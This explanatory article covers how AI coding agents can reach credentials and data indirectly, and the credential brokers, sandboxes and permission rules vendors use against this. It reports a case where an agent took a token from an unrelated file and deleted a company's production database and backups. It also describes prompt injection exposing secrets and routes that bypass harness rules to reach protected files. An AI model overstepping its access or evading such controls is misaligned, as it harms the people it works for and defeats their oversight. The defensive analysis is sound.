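# Indirect access: when an AI coding agent writes programs that use credentials or data it cannot see

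## What it means to reach a resource indirectly

In computer security, indirect access is the power to affect a resource through another program without having the right to access it directly. Researchers worked out much of the theory on the shared computers of the 1970s, and AI coding agents have made it a practical matter again. A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little human input. The model runs within a harness, the software that carries out its tool calls and applies permission rules. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, calls the harness "scaffolding software".

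Organisations often withhold secrets and private data from AI coding agents. A secret here means a credential, such as a password, key or token, that lets its holder act on a system. But the code an agent writes enters a pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and release it, and may end up running on a machine that holds the secrets and data the agent could not see. Outsiders can also influence that code through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows them. Whether withholding a secret protects the resource behind it therefore depends a good deal on what later programs do with the agent's code.

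### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly to an object such as a file. Authority is every effect the program can cause on that object, either directly or through its permitted interactions with other programs. Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from 1979 work by Bishop and Snyder.

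Miller and Shapiro give the example of two programs on a Unix machine, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the password file and Bob does not. Alice also has permission to send messages to Bob, and sends Bob copies of the file's text. Every step follows the system's rules, yet Bob receives the contents of a file it isn't allowed to open. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Bob lacks permission to read the file but has authority to read it.

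Miller's doctoral thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) reverses the example so that Bob writes. Bob has permission to talk to Alice, Alice has permission to write to the password file, and she writes any text Bob requests into it. An administrator could look up both permissions, but no list of permissions would show that Alice does what Bob asks, because that is a fact about her behavior. This version is closer to the situation of a coding agent, which affects the world mostly through text that other programs act on.

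Specialists still have trouble distinguishing permission from authority. In *Permity*, a post to a mailing list on capability security, Nicol (2026) proposed one new word for both, and Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page. Someone who checked only permissions might conclude that the file was a safe place for a secret, but the server would show it to every visitor. Karp added that a party's authority changes when the program it invokes starts behaving differently, even though the party's permissions stay the same. Such a change surprises most users of a system only occasionally, but a coding agent's work involves changing how programs behave all day.

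The distinction also reveals an ambiguity in the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should run with no more privilege than its task requires. Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" could mean permission or authority, and that the two readings differ greatly. They give the example of copying a file. The standard Unix copy command receives two file names as text, so it must be able to read and write all the files the user can in order to open whichever ones the user names. A user can get the same result by having the command shell open the two files first and pass them, already open, to a simpler program that needs access to nothing else.

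NIST lists least privilege among the practices that organisations already apply to AI agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that established security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting. Indirect access is one case where this adapting matters. An agent that may only edit a single repository has very few permissions, but its authority depends on what runs the code in that repository.

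### What an access graph can settle

A graph can represent a system's permissions, with a point for every program and resource and an arrow for every direct right of access. Checking whether Bob has permission to open a file today only requires looking for the arrow between them. Whether he will ever gain that permission is harder to determine, because it depends on the behaviour of every program that might grant it to him, and nobody can predict that in general. Miller and Shapiro say that a cautious analysis can still give "a reliable 'no' or 'maybe'".

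The same reasoning applies to authority. In their model, programs affect one another only by sending messages along permitted routes, and a program can get a new route only from another program it already has some connection to. So if no chain of arrows links Bob to the file, he cannot affect it, whatever the programs do. If a chain exists, the graph doesn't show whether he can affect the file, because each program along the way may pass on his influence or block it, and the arrows are the same in both cases.

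Miller sets this out as three nested sets:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Eventual authority (EA) is the set of effects that the parties will actually be able to cause. It is intractable to compute because it depends on everything the programs will do. TA is the bound from topology, meaning from the arrows alone. It is easy to compute and assumes that every program is hostile. BA lies between them and takes account of the behavior of programs that the analyst understands and is prepared to rely on. Any effect missing from TA or BA is also missing from EA, so either bound can show that an effect is impossible. TA rules out too few effects, so an administrator who used it would reject many harmless arrangements. BA rules out more, but it is reliable only if the programs relied on behave as the analyst believes. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal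 definitions of these notions, which Miller had stated informally.

A list of permissions, by contrast, cannot reliably rule out access. Miller and Shapiro discuss Karger and Herbert's proposal to give a security officer, after an incident, the names of everyone with access to a compromised object. Suppose that Alice, following good practice, had let Bob use the object only through an intermediary program that she could switch off. Even though nobody had done anything wrong, the officer's list would omit Bob, because his access depended partly on the intermediary's behaviour.

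### The nightly billing job

Suppose a company lets a coding agent edit one repository, which holds the source code of the company's billing system. Every night, a scheduled job runs the current code from the repository. The job has a database password, reads the customer records and writes the next day's invoices. The agent has no password, and the database refuses any connection the agent tries to open.

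No arrow runs from the agent to the database, so the agent does not have permission to access it. Whether the agent has authority depends on what it can influence. A party that writes a file can influence any program that reads it, so influence runs from the agent to the repository and from the repository to the job, which can query the database. This path connects the agent to the customer records, so by reachability alone the agent *may* have authority over them.

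Whether the agent has authority over the resource depends on how the parts along the path behave. If the job runs a frozen copy of the code, the agent's edits never reach it. If there is a gate between the repository and the job, where a person or a rule must approve each change, the agent's authority extends to whatever the gate lets through. The arrangement first described has neither, so the agent does have authority over the resource. In the mailing-list discussion that Nicol began, Miller insisted that authority is not the same as reachability.

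The billing job is in one respect worse for a defender than Alice. To get a more precise answer than "maybe", the defender has to rely on some programs to behave as expected. Alice can be one of them, because someone other than Bob decided how she works. But the defender can't rely on any billing code that the agent is free to rewrite, and must fall back on the crudest analysis, which assumes that the job may do anything its own permissions allow. The defender can still rely on the machinery around the code, such as the gate, the operating system and the database's own rules, and these can still limit the job considerably. If the job's database account is read-only, for example, no edit to the repository will let the job delete a customer through that account.

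For the agent to see any customer data, the job's output must also reach a place the agent can read, such as a log file or an error report attached to a ticket. Even if a company blocks every such route, the agent's code could still send out wrong invoices.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers what happens when someone runs a borrowed program on private data. He calls the borrowed program the "service" and the program that supplies the data the "customer". The service's owner may want the data. Lampson assumes that ordinary access control works perfectly, so the service can access only what the customer gives it, and observes that the service can still harm the customer in two ways.

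The service may fail to perform as advertised. Lampson sees no general technical remedy for that short of certifying the program, though the customer at least has the incorrect output as evidence. The service may also leak the customer's data to the service's owner, usually without any sign. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem.

In the billing example, the company is the customer, the billing code is the service, and the agent that wrote the code roughly corresponds to the service's owner. As in Lampson's case, a leak is harder to notice than a wrong charge. Someone the job overcharges may well complain, but a job that copies addresses into a log can still produce correct invoices every night. The company is better placed than Lampson's customer was in 1973 because it owns the billing code and can read it, whereas Lampson's service might be a proprietary program closed to inspection.

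Leaks can travel through storage channels, legitimate channels or covert channels, which are paths not meant for communication. Lampson proposes rules for blocking them and assumes that the confined program keeps no memory between calls. Otherwise, the program could save one caller's data and hand it over when the program's owner calls. A nightly job that keeps a cache of customer records between runs already breaks this condition. For a program without memory, total isolation, which means making no calls on any other program, is enough to prevent leaks. Lampson concedes that this rule is "quite impractical" because it forbids even requests to the operating system, some of which look innocent but can carry a signal.

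The rule of transitivity is more liberal. It allows a confined program to call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is also confined. Lampson stresses that confinement depends on the conditions under which a program runs and is not an intrinsic property of the program. For the billing job, the rule applies to every library the code loads and every outside service it contacts, some of which the agent may have chosen.

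Masking deals with outputs that have to exist. Lampson's example is the bill from a service that charges for its work. The service's owner has to see the charge, and the service could encode stolen data in the amount. Under masking, the caller determines everything that goes into such a channel, and the operating system has to enforce the caller's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson admits that enforcement may take substantial resources and mentions a less demanding alternative, which is to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate.

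Miller and Shapiro later described a software arrangement that prevents a program from leaking data through ordinary, overt channels. They compare it to a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The buyer can safely enter financial data because no wires come out of the box. In software, the customer accepts only code from the manufacturer and supplies every connection itself when the program starts. A coding agent and a billing job fit this arrangement fairly well, with the agent providing the code and the company providing the connections. However, a billing job has to read customer records and send invoices, so the company can choose which connections to make but cannot withhold them all.

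If an access graph has no path between two programs, they cannot exchange ordinary messages, but they may still communicate through a covert channel. One of Lampson's examples is a program that signals to another by varying the load it puts on a shared machine. Miller and Shapiro state that their model leaves covert channels aside.

### The confused deputy

A service can also do harm that its author did not intend. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Its engineers wanted statistics on how people used the language, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory, which also contained the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one user supplied the name of the billing file, the operating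 system let the compiler open it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file but could destroy it through the compiler. Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody added the licence for an unrelated purpose. He attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Having it check for forbidden names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users were allowed to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but soon encountered applications that needed more than two.

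Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who had no capability for the billing records could not give the compiler one.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern using a permission graph, where R is the set of permitted pairs. A confused deputy arises when (user, target) is not in R, (agent, target) is in R, and the agent reaches the target at the user's request. In the paper's example, an employee who may not see the personnel database asks an AI agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, fetches the figures. With the billing job, the coding agent takes the user's role and the job becomes the deputy, because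 (agent, database) is not in R and (job, database) is.

The usual fixes work poorly here. Siu and colleagues say that the deputy should act with the permissions of whoever gave the instruction. But a billing job that ran with the coding agent's permissions could not open the customer database, so the company would send no invoices. Capabilities also remove less of the danger here than in the Tymshare case. Hardy's compiler was trustworthy code that acted on a misleading file name, and it would have worked correctly if it had been given the right references. The company can give the billing job a reference to only the database it needs, but the agent's code will still determine what the job does with the records.

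### Three questions in place of one

Whether the agent "has access" to the customer database is therefore several questions, which can have different answers.

In the example, the agent learns the secret if the database password ever appears in something it reads. The company can make that much less likely with a credential broker, a separate service that holds the password and attaches it to approved requests, so even the billing code never handles it.

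The agent can cause the secret to be used every night if the job logs in and runs queries that the agent wrote. The broker doesn't change this as long as it approves the job's requests.

One question is whether the agent can change what happens to the data. This includes which records the job reads, what amounts it puts on the invoices and where it sends the results, including whether any go back to the agent. Information-flow control, which tracks data through a program and blocks it from forbidden destinations, can restrict where the results go, but it doesn't check whether an invoice for £400 should have been for £40.

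The answers can differ. A careless log entry might reveal the password to an agent that cannot use it, because the database accepts connections only from the job's machine. Or the company might let the agent decide when the billing job runs, while a program the agent cannot edit does all the processing. The agent could then cause the secret to be used without controlling what happens to the records. The harms also differ in scope and duration. A stolen password works wherever a system accepts it, until someone replaces it. Authority through the billing job works only through that job, but changing the password does not remove it, because the job receives the new one.

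None of the three questions is about the agent's motives. NIST distinguishes ordinary software flaws from risks peculiar to AI agents, including prompt injection, backdoored models, and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. Siu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from misalignment by whether the goal comes from an outside source with no authority to give orders or from the agent itself. An ordinary bug has no goal behind it. But suppose one line of the billing code writes customer addresses to a log that the whole company can read. A model might have left the line there after debugging, followed an instruction hidden in a bug report, or had some purpose of its own. In each case, the job runs the line with the same password and the addresses end up in the same log.

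In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they do not enforce any boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully cure this weakness, and so advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do, and to assess the possible damage as if an attacker could use the model's tools directly. A coding agent can edit a repository, so this assessment has to follow its edits through the pipeline to the billing job and whatever that job can reach.

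Bugs and deliberate backdoors differ in how often they occur and how hard they are to spot, and a backdoor may be written to look harmless to a reviewer. The value of inspecting the code therefore depends heavily on which one it contains, but a read-only database account prevents the job from deleting records in either case.

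## How coding agents are kept from seeing credentials

Programs usually receive their secrets when they start, either from a file or from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to each new program. A coding agent that runs commands in the same environment can normally read both. Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon's cloud company AWS, works in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that programs can reach. AWS encrypts the secrets that a user stores for Kiro, but exposes them as environment variables while the agent works. In Kiro's documentation page *Environment Variables*, AWS warns that the agent "may exfiltrate these secrets through code changes, logs, or external requests". AWS tells users to provide only the secrets a task needs and to use the agent only with repositories they trust.

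A company can block external requests and limit who reads the logs, but it has to let code changes out of the sandbox because they are the reason for using the agent. A key copied into a source file leaves with those changes.

Encrypted storage protects a secret from someone who steals the storage, but a program that receives the secret in order to use it gets the plain text. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, guidance for developers who run its agents, advises keeping long-lived credentials in a secrets manager, a service that stores them and controls who can fetch them. It also warns, "Injecting a stored secret into the environment still exposes it to agent-generated code."

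Vendors have three main ways to keep a credential's value from the agent. They can remove it before the agent starts, have a credential broker attach it to requests, or give the agent a name that another program exchanges for the value.

| Method | What the agent holds | Who holds the real secret | When the secret comes into use | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in the environment | The secret | The agent's own environment | Whenever a program there reads it | Whatever the program outputs |
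| Separation by phase | Nothing | The platform, and the setup script while it runs | Before the agent starts | Installed software and files |
| Credential broker | A placeholder or nothing | A service outside the sandbox | As a request leaves the sandbox | The remote service's reply |
| Secret reference | The secret's name | A secrets manager | When a wrapper program starts the command | The command's output |

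### Removing secrets before the agent starts

The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs each task in an isolated container on machines that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases. First, a setup script with access to the user's secrets and the network installs the libraries the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default. For example, the setup script can log in and download a private library, and the agent can then use the library without seeing the password.

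This protection comes from the order of events, so it doesn't require the agent to behave well. Even an attacker who took full control of the agent through prompt injection would find no secret in the environment, as long as the setup script hadn't saved a copy to a file.

Users can choose to give the agent internet access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists theft of code or secrets among the risks and recommends allowing only the domains a task needs. Users can also block every type of web request except the few that normally only read data.

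Separating the phases prevents the agent from doing any work that needs a secret after setup. On OpenAI's user forum, the user who started the thread *Codex scheme for operations requiring secret access after "setup" runs* called this "an almost immediate blocker to serious use" for projects that rely on private packages or repositories. That user suggested a second script that the agent could call to update the project's libraries, with access to the secrets while it ran. In another thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user described a Python program that sends requests to several language models and needs their keys as long as the container is running. Codex could write such a program without the keys but couldn't test it against the real services.

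*1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI's Codex* (Kromhout van der Meer and Menke, 2026) describes the same dilemma from the perspective of a company that sells password storage. Agents can finish real development tasks only if the workflows they run can use the necessary credentials, so developers who don't want to keep stepping in often make them available to those workflows.

### Attaching the secret to outgoing requests

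A credential broker lets programs in the sandbox use a secret without containing it. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, offers a broker for agents that work on a developer's own computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the user first stores a key in the computer's keychain, outside the sandbox. The program inside the sandbox receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the key. When the program sends a request, a proxy on the computer intercepts it and checks whether the destination should receive the key. If so, the proxy writes the real key into the request's authentication header, the field that proves who sent it, and forwards the request. The remote service receives a valid key and replies as usual.

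Docker lets users install add-on packages that need their own credentials. Unless a package comes with Docker's software, the user must approve those credentials and the domains that may receive them. If nobody is there to respond when the sandbox starts, Docker withholds any of these credentials that the user hasn't already approved.

The proxy must alter a request to attach a key, but most web traffic is encrypted all the way from the program to the remote service. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt the traffic, add the key and encrypt it again, which requires installing a certificate in the agent's environment so that programs there will accept the proxy. Alternatively, developers can give the agent a custom tool. When the agent calls it, a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. Anthropic notes that a proxy can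 also restrict which addresses the agent contacts, log every request, and keep credentials in one secure place instead of spreading them across many agents.

The remote service's reply can bring the secret back into the sandbox. An error message, for example, might repeat the request's headers, including the secret. For secrets that a user set up individually, Docker's proxy searches replies for the secret, including some encoded forms of it, and masks any match. Docker says this filtering "cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden".

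SSH is a protocol that developers use to log in to remote machines and exchange code. The private key it uses can stay on the developer's computer, in a small program that signs messages on request. Programs in the sandbox can ask for a signature, but they can't read or copy the key.

Docker offers a slightly different broker for sandboxes that run on remote servers. According to Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*, when a user sets up a secret for a service that Docker doesn't already support, the cloud proxy attaches it to any request for the chosen host, whether or not the request contains a placeholder. A program can therefore use the secret without referring to it in its code. Docker also warns that when a user signs in to a service from inside the agent, this can write credentials to the sandbox's files, and saved copies of the sandbox may then include them.

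Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company adopted a broker for its hosted service, which runs its model Claude on long tasks. In the first version, the container where Claude's code ran also held the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them by getting Claude to look there. An attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them. Anthropic considered limiting what each token could do, but reasoned that this would mean assuming there were things Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and Claude was becoming steadily more capable. It decided instead to put the tokens where the sandbox couldn't reach them.

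In the new design, a vault outside the sandbox holds the tokens for outside services. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call. Even the harness never receives the credential. While preparing the sandbox, Anthropic uses a code repository's access token to download the code and set up the connection. Claude can then fetch and upload changes without handling the token.

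Some keys may remain in the sandbox even with a broker. In OpenAI's design, the program that connects a sandbox to OpenAI's service needs its own key, which the agent's code can read. OpenAI limits the damage by making this key useful only for connecting environments, and tells developers to keep the more powerful application key outside the sandbox.

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as companies that now offer some version of this arrangement. Infisical has also built its own broker.

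### Giving the agent a name for the secret

AWS has a different method for agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, that can run commands and would otherwise fetch secrets themselves. *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a plugin for Secrets Manager, the AWS service that stores secrets. In place of a password, the agent writes a reference that contains only the secret's name. A wrapper program looks up the password, fills it in, and runs the command as a child process (a program started by another program). The agent gets back the command's output.

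The plugin also includes a hook, a check that runs before each of the agent's tool calls. If the agent tries to fetch a secret's value directly, the hook blocks the call and tells the agent to use a reference.

AWS calls the arrangement "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". It prevents the most common kind of leak, in which the secret's value enters the conversation with the model and from there reaches logs or other tools, but AWS says it can't stop every workaround. One weakness is that the account the wrapper uses must have permission to read the secret, so AWS recommends giving that account access to as few secrets as possible and monitoring its use. In Docker's arrangement, programs in the sandbox have no permission to read secrets.

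The method also offers less protection when the agent wrote the program that receives the secret. Most of AWS's examples launch standard tools, such as a database client, but one passes a database password to an application in a container. If the agent wrote that application, its code receives the password in plain text, even though the model has never seen it. Unlike a reference, a broker also keeps the secret from code the model writes.

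The product that Kromhout van der Meer and Menke announced also uses references. TechIntelPro's *1Password Secures Coding Agents with OpenAI Codex* reports that Codex can refer to stored credentials without their values appearing in code or terminals. Nick Steele, who works on agent security at OpenAI, said this gives agents access at runtime without anyone copying credentials into prompts, local files or repositories.

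### The case for withholding

An agent that never holds a secret can't print it, log it or commit it to a repository, whatever mistakes it makes or instructions it follows. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* adds that a thief can use even a token issued for a single call as long as it stays valid.

Leaked credentials can keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked, according to its annual study, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. The figure had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so owners had cancelled only a small part of the remaining credentials in that time.

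GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of public commits grew by 43%, so leaked secrets per commit fell slightly. The growth in the total is therefore weak evidence that coding had become more careless.

GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This doesn't show that the agent caused the difference. GitGuardian points out that developers still decide what to accept and publish, and can override an assistant's warnings. In a press release, GitGuardian (2026) added that AI tools have brought in less experienced developers, who may know less about security. A broker would stop an agent from writing a key into a file by itself, but wouldn't stop a developer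 from pasting one in, and GitGuardian's figures don't separate these two cases.

GitGuardian also analyzed data from 6,943 machines compromised in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack campaign that spread through software packages. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each on average. More than half of the machines belonged to automated pipelines, and the rest were mostly developers' own computers. A coding agent on such a machine may find a copy that everyone has forgotten.

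In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026 and says the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that when the agent's credentials didn't match, it found a token in an unrelated file. The token belonged to an account with Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the data.

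The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed the agent to delete the database. It adds that the company eventually got its data back, and that some details come from the chatbot's explanation, which may be unreliable. The agent couldn't have sent the delete command if the token had been out of its reach, either in a vault or in a file that a rule stopped it from reading.

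Withholding credentials also makes it easier to cut off access later. When a user removes a service's key from Docker's local store, the change applies to sandboxes that are already running, without a restart. Any program that was misusing the key through the proxy loses access to it. Removing the key doesn't undo what the program has already deleted or sent, but the sandbox holds no copy of the key that someone could use elsewhere.

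Copies of credentials are much harder to deal with. According to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026), only the person who created a workspace token could see or revoke it until November 2026. An administrator who suspected that a colleague's token had leaked had to ask that colleague to revoke it.

Stolen secrets can create a lot of work even when no coding agent leaked them, as a break-in at Railway itself showed in October 2026. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the attacker decrypted stored customer variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Because Railway couldn't tell at first which users were affected, Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, advised all of them to replace every key stored with Railway and check the logs of the services those keys opened. Railway had paused deployments at the time, so customers couldn't release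 new versions of their software. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI usage.

The Railway attack also shows a risk of using credential brokers. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker was looking for AI providers' keys to sell, and a platform that stores keys for many customers is an obvious place to look. A broker similarly gathers secrets in one place, which makes them easier to guard and replace, but anyone who breaks into it may get all of them at once.

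### Using a secret without seeing it

A broker hides a secret's value from the agent but still lets the agent use the secret. Ubl and Arora (2026) state this limit explicitly in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, although they write for Vercel, a hosting company that sells such a broker. Their proxy prevents a program from copying a secret and reusing it elsewhere, but while the system is running, the program can still make unexpected calls through the proxy, which attaches the secret to them.

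Ubl and Arora rank several designs by how well they separate the harness, the secrets and the code the agent writes. In the weakest, which they describe as the default for most teams, all three share one environment. Adding a proxy hides the values of the secrets it handles from the agent's code, but the code can still interfere with everything else. Placing the harness and the code together in a sandbox protects the company's other systems, but leaves the harness's credentials exposed to the code. Their preferred design runs the harness and the code on separate machines, with a proxy attaching secrets to the code's requests, though the code can still misuse a secret while it runs.

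In the PocketOS case, a broker would have helped only if it had refused to attach the token to the deletion request. If the company had moved the token from the forgotten file into a broker that allowed requests to Railway, the agent could have sent the same deletion command without seeing the token. The broker would have added the token, and Railway would have deleted the same volume because the token permitted it.

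How much a broker protects a secret therefore depends on its scope, meaning the requests it will attach the secret to. Docker users can limit a secret to one sandbox and to certain domains. This stops a program from sending the key to a server outside those domains, but it doesn't control which requests the program makes to an allowed domain, which may accept both a harmless query and a command to delete everything. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's list, and that developers should take particular care when an agent has broad credentials for one of them.

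Ubl and Arora recommend limiting what each tool can access. For example, when an agent handles one customer's support request, the developer should give it a tool that can access only that customer's records. If the tool accepted a customer number, a prompt injection could substitute another customer's. Limiting access this way works well when the developer knows in advance which records the task needs. The nightly billing job described earlier needs every customer's records, so its tool would have to access them all.

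A credential's scope can also be wider than its designers intended. In the October attack on Railway, the intruder first obtained a credential that Railway had meant only for completing builds, which turn source code into a running program. Cooper and colleagues found that an internal scheduling system also accepted it, so the attacker could read records of other builds, including some of the secrets passed to them. PocketOS had misjudged its token's scope in a similar way. A broker whose rules contain the same kind of mistake would allow the same misuse.

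Some practitioners consider it enough that an agent can use a credential without seeing it. TRM Labs' *Never give an AI agent a credential* describes how the company, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, put a broker between its agents and the services they call. The secrets stayed in its existing vault, under the same access policies. The company argues that an attacker who takes over an agent can do less damage because the agent holds only a placeholder. This limits theft, but the attacker can still make any request that the broker approves.

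Gold (2026), an infrastructure engineer, accepts weaker protection in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*. Gold gives coding agents access to SSH keys, an email password and live production machines. The secrets are in a vault, and commands fetch them by name, so the agents generally use them without seeing their values, though they could read them if they tried. Gold compares this to giving an inexperienced colleague the access the job requires, and says it saves time because an agent with such access can investigate a fault, release a fix and check that it worked.

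Gold calls it "silly" to talk as if hiding credentials removed the biggest risk. An agent that never sees the key but has full administrator access to a production server can still wipe it. Gold concedes that a proxy can limit access, make it easier to revoke and leave a record of what happened.

The PocketOS incident supports Gold's point about damage, because the agent needed only a single command to cause it. The point applies less to theft, because a copied key may keep working for years, judging by GitGuardian's figures. Gold's trust in the agents also depends on newer models being much harder to trick with hidden instructions, and it extends only to code that Gold already trusts. Gold writes that opening an unfamiliar GitHub project with the same access would be a "very bad idea".

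## A test case: source files the compiler may read and the agent may not

A program that uses a password seldom needs to show it to anyone, so a credential broker can keep the password out of the agent's environment. Source code is harder to withhold, because the compiler needs the full text of every file in the build and usually runs in the agent's environment when the agent tests its own changes.

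*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes this problem in a research project at the University of Iowa. Shobhan Roy uses Anthropic's Claude Code on a flow solver, a program that calculates how fluids move. Such solvers usually have an open-source base, to which a research group adds its own models of materials and chemical reactions. The models may contain unpublished work, and some have licences that let the group publish results but not share the algorithms. If the agent reads a model file, the text goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. But the solver won't build without the model files, and the agent is useful mainly because it can edit the code, compile it and use the error messages to correct its edits.

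Roy therefore wanted a simple rule, that the compiler may read the files and the agent may not. "The agent" here includes the model and everything the harness runs for it, such as its file tools, its command shell and any program started from that shell. None of these may bring the text of a protected file into the model's context, except in the output of an ordinary build. An error message may quote the line it refers to, and the compiled program will contain numerical constants from the protected files. The exception doesn't cover the compiler's other modes, some of which can print an entire file. The rule thus limits what the agent learns about the files, but it doesn't provide noninterference, the stronger property that the agent learns nothing about them.

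The study takes the position of an ordinary user without administrator rights on the host machine, who can't alter the harness or load a security policy into the operating system's kernel. Roy doesn't treat the model as hostile but doesn't rely on its cooperation either, because an agent may misread its task or act on text it finds in a file.

### What each mechanism can express

The agent's shell starts the compiler, which runs in the same container and under the same user account as the agent. When the compiler opens a protected file, the read looks the same as one by the agent. The two reads differ in their purpose and in where the text ends up. The compiler turns the text into compiled code on the same machine, while the agent's read puts it in the model's context.

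Four mechanisms stand between the agent and the files in Roy's setup:

| Mechanism | What it can refer to | Routes it refuses, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A user account and the folders made available to it | 0 |
| Permission rules | The text of a command, or a path | 3 |
| Sandbox | A path | 9 |
| Written instructions | A purpose | 0 |

Anthropic advises users who want a single boundary around all of Claude Code's tools to run it inside a container or virtual machine. That protects the rest of the computer, but the whole project has to be inside, including the protected files, because the build needs them. The boundary can't separate the compiler from other programs the agent runs inside it, so those programs can read the files too.

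The permission rules include a deny list of commands and paths, and the harness refuses any tool call that matches an entry. Anthropic says a rule on a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rules also don't apply to files that a running program, such as a compiler, opens itself.

The sandbox does apply to running programs, because the operating system enforces it on shell commands and everything they start, whatever the text of the command. But it restricts access by path, so blocking a path for the agent's shell also blocks it for the compiler, and the build fails. The user can exempt the build's commands by name, but the exemption covers every mode of the compiler. Anthropic warns that an exempt command runs with the user's full access, and that Claude may be able to edit the files such a command acts on. Claude's built-in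 file tools are outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead.

Roy can state the full rule only in the instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of each session. Nothing enforces that file, and *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models follow such instructions only probabilistically. The container, the permission rules and the sandbox can refuse a read, but none of them can base the refusal on which program is reading.

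### Fifteen routes to a protected file

Roy listed fifteen routes by which protected text could reach the model and judged whether the permission rules and the sandbox would block each one. Both would block two of the routes, only the sandbox would block seven, and only the permission rules would block one. Neither would block the remaining five.

Only the permission rules block the agent's built-in file-reading tool. Only the sandbox blocks the seven routes that use commands whose text doesn't match any entry on the deny list. In the five routes that neither blocks, the agent gets a program to run under a name that the rules already permit. Roy considers the compiler the most important of these because the build depends on the same permission that the route uses.

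Roy reached these results mostly by reasoning. Rating fifteen routes against four mechanisms took sixty judgements. Thirty follow directly from the setup, because the container holds all the files and the instructions enforce nothing. Of the other thirty, Roy read four from the configured rules, took five from Anthropic's statements of scope, and inferred twenty-one from those statements or from how command shells work. Roy ran only two of the routes, in a July 2026 trial on decoy files, and the harness refused both. No one else rated the routes.

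Roy explains that a successful attempt on the real files would have leaked them, while a failed one would show only that one wording of one command didn't work. That is a good reason not to test on the real files, but a successful attempt on the decoy would have confirmed a gap without leaking anything. Roy chose the fifteen routes from a 2003 catalogue of indirect paths, Anthropic's documentation and earlier public demonstrations, so finding five uncovered doesn't mean that a third of attempts would succeed.

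Some of the judgements may already be out of date. Anthropic now describes a check that compares a shell command's input file with the user's rules on reading, so the permission rules may now block more routes. Anthropic also merges paths from the permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so a single entry can block both the file tools and the shell from accessing a file. That works well for a file that nothing in the project needs to read, but here it would also stop the compiler from reading the source files.

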